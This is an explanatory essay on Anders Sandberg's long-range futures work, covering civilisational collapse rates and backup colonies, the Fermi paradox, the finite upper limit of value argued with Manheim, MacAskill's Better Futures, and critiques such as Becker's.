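Before writing his chapter on the lifespan of civilisations, Sandberg read historians' grand theories of rise and decline. He found them all compelling, but they contradicted one another, so he relied on his lifespan data instead and fitted different curves to it. Exponential decay fitted best, which means the hazard rate is constant, so a surviving society is equally likely to fall in the next year whether it is young or old. He found the same for European kingdoms and other states. This evidence suggests that societies collapse through bad luck rather than ageing.

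In 2011, Samuel Arbesman reported that the lifespans of empires follow an exponential pattern, which implies a constant risk of collapse. According to Sivadas, in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, the book draft extends this pattern to several other datasets. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, also found a constant risk, of 0.35% a year, among 87 civilisations that lasted between 14 and 1,150 years. (Harper gives their half-life as 82 years, but that rate implies about 198.) However, *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, which appears in the same almanac and covers the same period, reports that the risk rises with age.

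The most serious evidence against Sandberg comes from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023). The paper applies survival analysis, which researchers use to study death in organisms and failure in machines, to 324 premodern states over five thousand years. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. One of the researchers, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, said in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether it collapses when they strike.

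The studies count different things, since a civilisation can outlive many states. Curve fitting can also hide ageing. If fragile societies fall early and sturdier ones remain, the average risk can look flat even though every society is getting weaker. Scheffer and colleagues probably have the better evidence on states, and their result makes "just bad luck" hard to defend as a general rule. For a project that takes millions of years, though, the first two centuries hardly matter. Both accounts have a roughly constant risk after that, and the level of that risk matters more.

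Suppose that a civilisation has a half-life of 300 years and starts a project that takes 3,000. It has to survive ten half-lives, and the chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Sandberg's remedy is to have backup civilisations that can resettle the space of any that collapse. Ten of them would change the odds as follows, if the project continues as long as one is standing:

| Arrangement | Chance of finishing |
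|---|---|
| One civilisation | 0.1% |
| Ten that always collapse together | 0.1% |
| Ten that collapse independently, with no rebuilding | 1% |
| Ten that collapse independently, with survivors rebuilding the others every century | Over 99.99% |
| The same, but with a tenth of the risk striking all ten at once | 50% |

Having ten copies of a civilisation does little unless the survivors rebuild the ones that collapse. If they do, civilisation is lost only if all ten collapse in the same century, which has about a one in seven million chance of happening. Ten copies would then have roughly a one in four chance of lasting a billion years, and twenty would almost certainly last that long. In their 2012 report, *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong showed that, in general, the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time to leave some chance of lasting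 forever.

All of this depends on the copies failing independently. In the last row, the risk shared by all copies has a half-life of 3,000 years, however many backups there are. Distance protects against a supernova or a local war, but probably not against a bad idea that everyone adopts or a software flaw that every colony inherited from Earth.

A project might also outlast the society that started it. Sandberg points out that surprisingly few cities have died, and that people have lived in Jericho since shortly after the Ice Age. A mostly automated project might be more like a city than an empire.

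### Whether spreading out ends the dangerous period

Many people who study existential risk believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a few centuries of unusually high extinction risk that will be followed by lasting safety. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the chance of such a disaster within a thousand years would be 84%.

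Settling space is one possible way out. Jebari and Adler (2025) describe a political one in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a Mimir Center working paper. They argue that a system of global institutions will probably emerge over the next century or two. It would make war between great powers less likely, slow arms races in AI and biological weapons, and help countries cooperate against pandemics and asteroids. They draw on several theories of international relations, including Deudney's proposal for shared control of the most destructive weapons without a world state.

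The mechanisms are believable, but the forecast is less convincing. One of Jebari and Adler's sources, James Burnham, argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire, and neither has happened. They also admit that it is hard to say how much the risk would fall. For humanity to expect to last a million years, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century, well over a thousand times lower than Ord's estimate.

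Spreading out could help with dangers that distance can block, once the colonies can survive without Earth. It would do much less about the AI dangers in Ord's estimate, and it might undermine the kind of government that Jebari and Adler are counting on. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and that we might want to settle beforehand what should be true for all our descendants. So it probably matters that institutions come before distant colonies.

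### The missing aliens

If humans could do all this, aliens could have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards and found that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million. That makes the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, much harder to resolve. Most civilisations staying at home wouldn't be enough to explain it, because a single breakaway group could start the expansion.

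One explanation for why we see no aliens is that civilisations destroy themselves before they can spread. Armstrong and Sandberg think their result makes this less likely, since virtually every civilisation across millions of galaxies would have to destroy itself. Another explanation is that no other civilisations exist. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that scientists know so little about how life begins that an empty universe shouldn't surprise anyone.

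Sandberg also likes Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, and says he had all the pieces of it in a chapter of his own but didn't put them together. Hanson supposes that some civilisations expand and that no new intelligent species evolves in the space they fill. Any young species must then be in a region that nobody has reached yet, which would explain both the empty sky and why we appeared so early in the history of the universe. Humanity might meet other expanding civilisations in a billion years or so. In that case it would never get all four billion galaxies, and by waiting it would lose more of them than it would to the expansion of the universe alone, because its neighbours would be taking galaxies too.

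The model leaves Sandberg with a puzzle, because if huge civilisations fill the later universe, it is odd that we aren't living in one. He suggests they might merge into a few enormous minds, so that most individuals who ever live are small, early ones like us, but he isn't convinced. He thinks arguments from our own existence are unreliable and that almost any direct evidence should outweigh them.

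## How much value the future could hold, and whether the question matters now

Humanity could reach only a finite number of galaxies, and Sandberg thinks the value anyone could get out of them is finite too. He made the case with David Manheim, a policy researcher, after the philosopher William MacAskill opened a conference by remarking that economic growth has to end eventually. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that he began calculating during the talk and tweeting about it. Manheim tweeted a reply from the back of the room, and by the coffee break they had the idea for a paper.

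### From finite matter to finite value

*What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) starts from the expansion of the universe, which leaves only a finite amount of matter and energy within reach.

Their next premise is that finite matter in a finite space can store only a finite amount of information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit in 1981:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

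where I is the number of bits, R the radius of the region, E the energy in it, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For the Milky Way this comes to a few times 10¹⁰⁶ bits. The paper's main text has 10¹³⁴, apparently because it multiplies a limit for one cubic centimetre by the volume of the galaxy. That limit grows with a region's surface area, so the figure is far too high, but a finite number is all the argument needs.

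The third premise is that valuing something is a physical process. If someone prefers one painting to another, their brain has to store the preference or be able to work it out. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ ranks. With three bits there are eight ranks, and a ninth painting would have to share a rank with another. A memory the size of the galaxy could distinguish an enormous number of ranks, but the number would still be finite, so there would be a highest rank.

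### Why growth would have to slow

If an economy grows by 1% a year for 10,000 years, it becomes about 10⁴³ times larger. The Milky Way has a mass of about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, including its dark matter. Even if the economy used the whole galaxy, each kilogram would have to produce about five times as much as the whole world economy does today. It couldn't use the whole galaxy, because 10,000 years isn't long enough to cross it.

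Sandberg and Manheim work out how fast the economy could grow on average over 100,000 years, using deliberately absurd assumptions:

| What the whole Milky Way becomes | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at its 2007 price | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People who each produce as much as the whole world does today | 0.1% |
| People who each produce 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year | 0.3% |

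The rates are all low because, over such a long time, a final total ten times larger raises the annual rate by only about 0.002 percentage points. For the same reason, the rates hardly change if all future human income is valued at $5 quadrillion, as the paper's own assumptions imply, instead of the $50 quadrillion it uses.

The table assumes that each person's output has a fixed value. Sandberg's counterexample is the Mona Lisa, whose price has little to do with its atoms. If people kept valuing an unchanged world more, they would pay more for it, and the economy could grow without extra matter. But he argues that this growth would end, because a brain can hold only a limited number of levels of appreciation. Eventually two paintings would both seem as valuable as anything could, and their owner couldn't choose between them.

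That limit is extremely remote. One extra bit doubles the largest number a memory can hold, and an economy growing at 1% doubles about every 70 years. At that rate, a mind with a billion bits set aside for rating paintings could keep raising its ratings for 70 billion years. With a memory the size of the galaxy, it could do so for about 10¹⁰⁸ years, long after protons may have decayed. So the information limit means that appreciation can't rise forever, but it gives no reason to expect growth to slow in the next 100,000 years. To argue that it will, Sandberg and Manheim need to claim that people can get only so much out of a painting. This seems right, and they themselves doubt that value could consist of storing huge numbers.

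### Objections to the premises

Some philosophers think things can have value whether or not anyone values them. Sandberg seems to agree, at least about diversity. He told Hear This Idea that a varied ecosystem is good even if nobody ever sees it and nothing in it is conscious. A limit on what brains can represent doesn't obviously apply to that kind of value. The paper responds that every choice requires a physical comparison, so value that nobody can represent can't affect a decision. This makes the claim much narrower, because it limits only the value that can affect decisions. Sandberg admits that readers who wanted a metaphysical limit on value may feel cheated.

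Many people would also say that a human life is worth more than any number of bananas, which seems to give a life infinite value. Sandberg and Manheim answer that in a finite universe, ordinary numbers can express the same preference. Suppose one A is better than any amount of B, one B is better than any amount of C, and the universe has room for at most M of each. They count each C as 1, each B as M + 1 and each A as M² + 1. The value for A is slightly too small. If M is 10, one A counts as 101, but ten Bs and ten Cs together count as 120 and would wrongly outweigh it. The proof works if each A counts as (M + 1)² instead, which is 121 in this example.

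In a comment on Manheim's summary of *The Upper Limit of Value*, one reader pointed out that people don't know M. Someone whose values were set up for a world with 1,000 bananas might give up their life for a million bananas. Manheim accepted the point and said it made finding the limit important.

The physics could also be wrong. According to *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021), the evidence doesn't settle whether a finite volume can contain only finite information. Sandberg and Manheim reply that even if space is continuous, noise would stop anyone from storing unlimited information in a finite volume.

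Uncertainty about physics is a more serious problem for the paper. When Manheim posted his summary, *The Upper Limit of Value*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader put the chance that physics allows infinities at more than 0.1%. Any nonzero chance of infinite value gives an infinite expected value. The paper argues that people should ignore a probability so small that no possible evidence could convince them the event had happened. That might justify ignoring a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰, but not one in a thousand. Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any chance of error brings the infinity back. Their result holds only if current physics is right, so anyone unsure about that still needs a way to handle infinite values.

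Even with current physics, a limit on the number of ranks doesn't limit the distance between them. Suppose someone would give up a guaranteed B for a one in a million chance of A and otherwise nothing. They must value A at least a million times as much as B, although there are only three ranks (A, B and nothing). To limit that ratio, the paper again relies on its argument about tiny probabilities. It sets the smallest meaningful probability at about one in exp(10¹²³), based on the number of quantum states of the visible universe. This step is much more disputable than the claim that the amount of matter is finite.

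### Whether designs stop improving

Wiblin once argued on Twitter that for any goal, a given amount of matter must have a best possible arrangement. Others replied that people might keep finding 1% improvements forever. Wiblin is right if the number of arrangements is finite, because at least one must then be as good as or better than all the others. Even if improvements continued forever, the total gain could be limited. For example, a machine whose efficiency rose from 90% to 99%, then 99.9%, and so on would never be more than about 11% better than at the start.

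Finding the best arrangement could still take an extremely long time, since each extra bit needed to describe a design doubles the number of designs to search. Sandberg expects engineers to finish fairly soon where theory sets a clear limit. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light (he said a third), so a new cable could be at most 50% faster. A starship with a laser-driven sail might also have a single best design. A ship that carries a whole society for centuries would be much harder to optimise, because the society has to remain stable too. People don't agree on what they are trying to optimise in art, or in making peace in the Middle East.

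Toby Ord made a bet with the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who died in 2022, that by the time humanity meets aliens, it will have no fundamentally new technologies left to discover. Eckersley thought people could keep combining things endlessly. Sandberg seems to agree with Ord that the basic components will run out, and with Eckersley that people will keep building new things from them, because their goals will keep changing. Who wins the bet may depend on what counts as "fundamentally new".

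### Three futures

Sandberg described three very different good futures to 80,000 Hours. In the first, people leave half the Earth as wilderness and live sustainably on the other half, while others spread to the stars and eventually to other galaxies. In the second, humanity is uploaded and runs on solar power from part of the Sahara. In the third, our descendants discover kinds of value that nobody alive today can imagine.

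The first two differ enormously in scale. The whole Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the uploaded civilisation would use only a small part of that. If value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, the small future is worth almost nothing next to the large one. Sandberg isn't sure that it does. He points out that few people would be upset to hear that the future will contain 10⁹⁰ people instead of 10¹⁰⁰, although that is only one ten-billionth as many. He also wonders whether a trillion pleasant Cotswold villages, where everyone watches cricket and drinks tea, would be much better than a smaller number. But he also says that people can't naturally grasp such large numbers, and the inhabitants of the trillionth village would enjoy their lives as much as anyone.

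Expansion could also do harm. Turning millions of planets into jungles might create a vast amount of animal suffering, and some environmental ethicists think that even a lifeless sand dune on Mars deserves respect.

The third future could make this comparison irrelevant. Sandberg suggests that value has appeared in steps, first with complex life, then with consciousness, and later with creatures that care about justice. He sees no reason for the process to end with humans. In Laurenson's interview *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity* (2020), he imagined beings with "Consciousness Prime", who would feel sorry for us because we lacked the thing that makes life worth living. We might be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest good. This is a useful warning against certainty, but it relies on a single history, and humans, who are at the latest step, decided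 what counted as a step.

### Why Sandberg wants a coral reef

Sandberg's ideal future is like a coral reef, with many kinds of posthumans, some as big as whales and others as small as worms. He favors this variety partly because he is uncertain about values. If some people live in villages, others build Dyson spheres and others think enormous thoughts, at least one group may be doing the right thing. Variety might also produce new kinds of value. He told Laurenson that he dreads a future that becomes permanently uniform or bad.

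Sandberg doesn't think humanity can eliminate all suffering, but he considers a diverse future worth having anyway. The beings who suffer might disagree, and he hasn't said how much suffering would be too much. He also admits that there is no good measure of diversity, so it is hard to say when more of it would no longer justify the suffering.

His preference for variety makes him wary of a "singleton", a single order that controls the whole of civilisation. A singleton might prevent humanity from destroying itself, but it would reduce people's autonomy. If its values were even subtly bad, most of the future's value could be lost. He also doubts that everyone will merge into one galactic mind, because processing information is more efficient when the work is divided.

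Even a reef seems to need some shared rules, though. Sandberg's example of a humble society surviving inside a grand one is the Amish, whom American law protects. His village might similarly need an agreement that its neighbours won't fill the night sky with megastructures. Someone would have to enforce it, so his objection works better against control over how people live than against shared rules.

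Wiblin asked how much value would be lost if superintelligence were physically impossible. Sandberg thought it might not be very much, since robots could mine asteroids and build Dyson spheres with no more intelligence than many animals have. He made an exception for value that only a superintelligence could discover or create. That exception is large because his third future depends on values that humans may be unable to recognise.

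### How narrow the target is

A civilisation could survive and spread but still get only a small part of the value available to it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that this problem is probably about as important as survival. He supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would gain 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. He accepts that improving the future is probably harder than preventing disasters, so the ratio doesn't show where effort would do the most good.

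In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a near-best future to an island that a ship might miss. They define "near-best" as at least 90% as good as the best feasible future, and model value as a product of several factors. If there were ten factors and humanity got 80% of the way on each, the future would be only 11% as good as the best. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that the factors are never below zero, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that even a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could be wonderful for the people in it.

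If as few futures come close to the best as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, most of Sandberg's coral reef would fall short, because most of its inhabitants would be pursuing something other than the best. The reef looks much better if variety is valuable in itself, or if more of the same good thing eventually adds less value. In practice the two approaches are similar. MacAskill wants humanity to aim first for "viatopia", a state of low existential risk in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. Sandberg wants to keep the future open for much the same reason.

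### Whether any of this matters now

Calculating the upper limit of value has little practical use, and Manheim wrote that further work on it might be interesting but is low value. The limit does have one implication for economics. Economists often give future benefits less weight because money invested today would grow in the meantime. That reason becomes much weaker if growth has to slow almost to nothing, but only over periods far longer than governments plan for.

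Sandberg's better answer is that people may have to settle some rules before they are too spread out to agree on them. MacAskill also includes space governance among the things to work on now. A rule about who may claim asteroids or other planets would be hard to introduce once somebody owned them, so estimates of what those resources could do might help people negotiate one. The reason for studying how to move a galaxy now is much less clear.

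Another complaint is that these futures contain no recognisable people. Sandberg admits that his draft describes a grandiose future "with nobody around". He can't say what a posthuman Mrs Brown would do on an ordinary day, so he describes the limits within which she would live. He would also like to write a popular version that makes readers care about reaching that future. Leaving out her daily life is reasonable in a book about physics, but it is a bigger gap in a book about how good the future could be, because that depends on what her life would be like. The draft does have a chapter on what should be done with the universe under different theories of value.

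The astrophysicist and science journalist Adam Becker makes a broader attack in his book *More Everything Forever*. According to Hachette's page *More Everything Forever* (2025), his main targets are billionaires such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, who want trillions of people living in space and superintelligent AIs serving them. In the Commonwealth Club's summary, *Adam Becker* (2025), he complains that such obsessions distort public debate and distract people from real social problems.

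Del Río Rodríguez's notes on *More Everything Forever* describe a chapter in which Becker interviews Sandberg in Oxford and dwells on the medallion Sandberg wears because he has signed up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death. In the same chapter, Becker dismisses mind uploading and large-scale energy extraction as fantasy, and calls filling space with humans imperialist. *Grand Futures* covers these subjects, but the notes mention no discussion of the draft. The article *The toxic ideology of longtermism* criticises the view, which it associates with FHI, that humanity will either destroy itself or have a glorious future. Neither the chapter nor the article criticises Sandberg's calculations.

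The complaint about billionaires choosing everyone's future doesn't fit Sandberg well, since he wants room for people who would rather stay in their village. Whether visions like his take money and attention away from climate change is an empirical question, but a single unpublished book can't have taken much. Becker has a better point that nuclear war and climate change are mainly political problems, which technology alone won't solve. *Grand Futures* skips over how those problems get solved, so a reader could easily conclude that engineering is the main obstacle. Sandberg doesn't seem to think so, since he put the book aside to write one about institutions.
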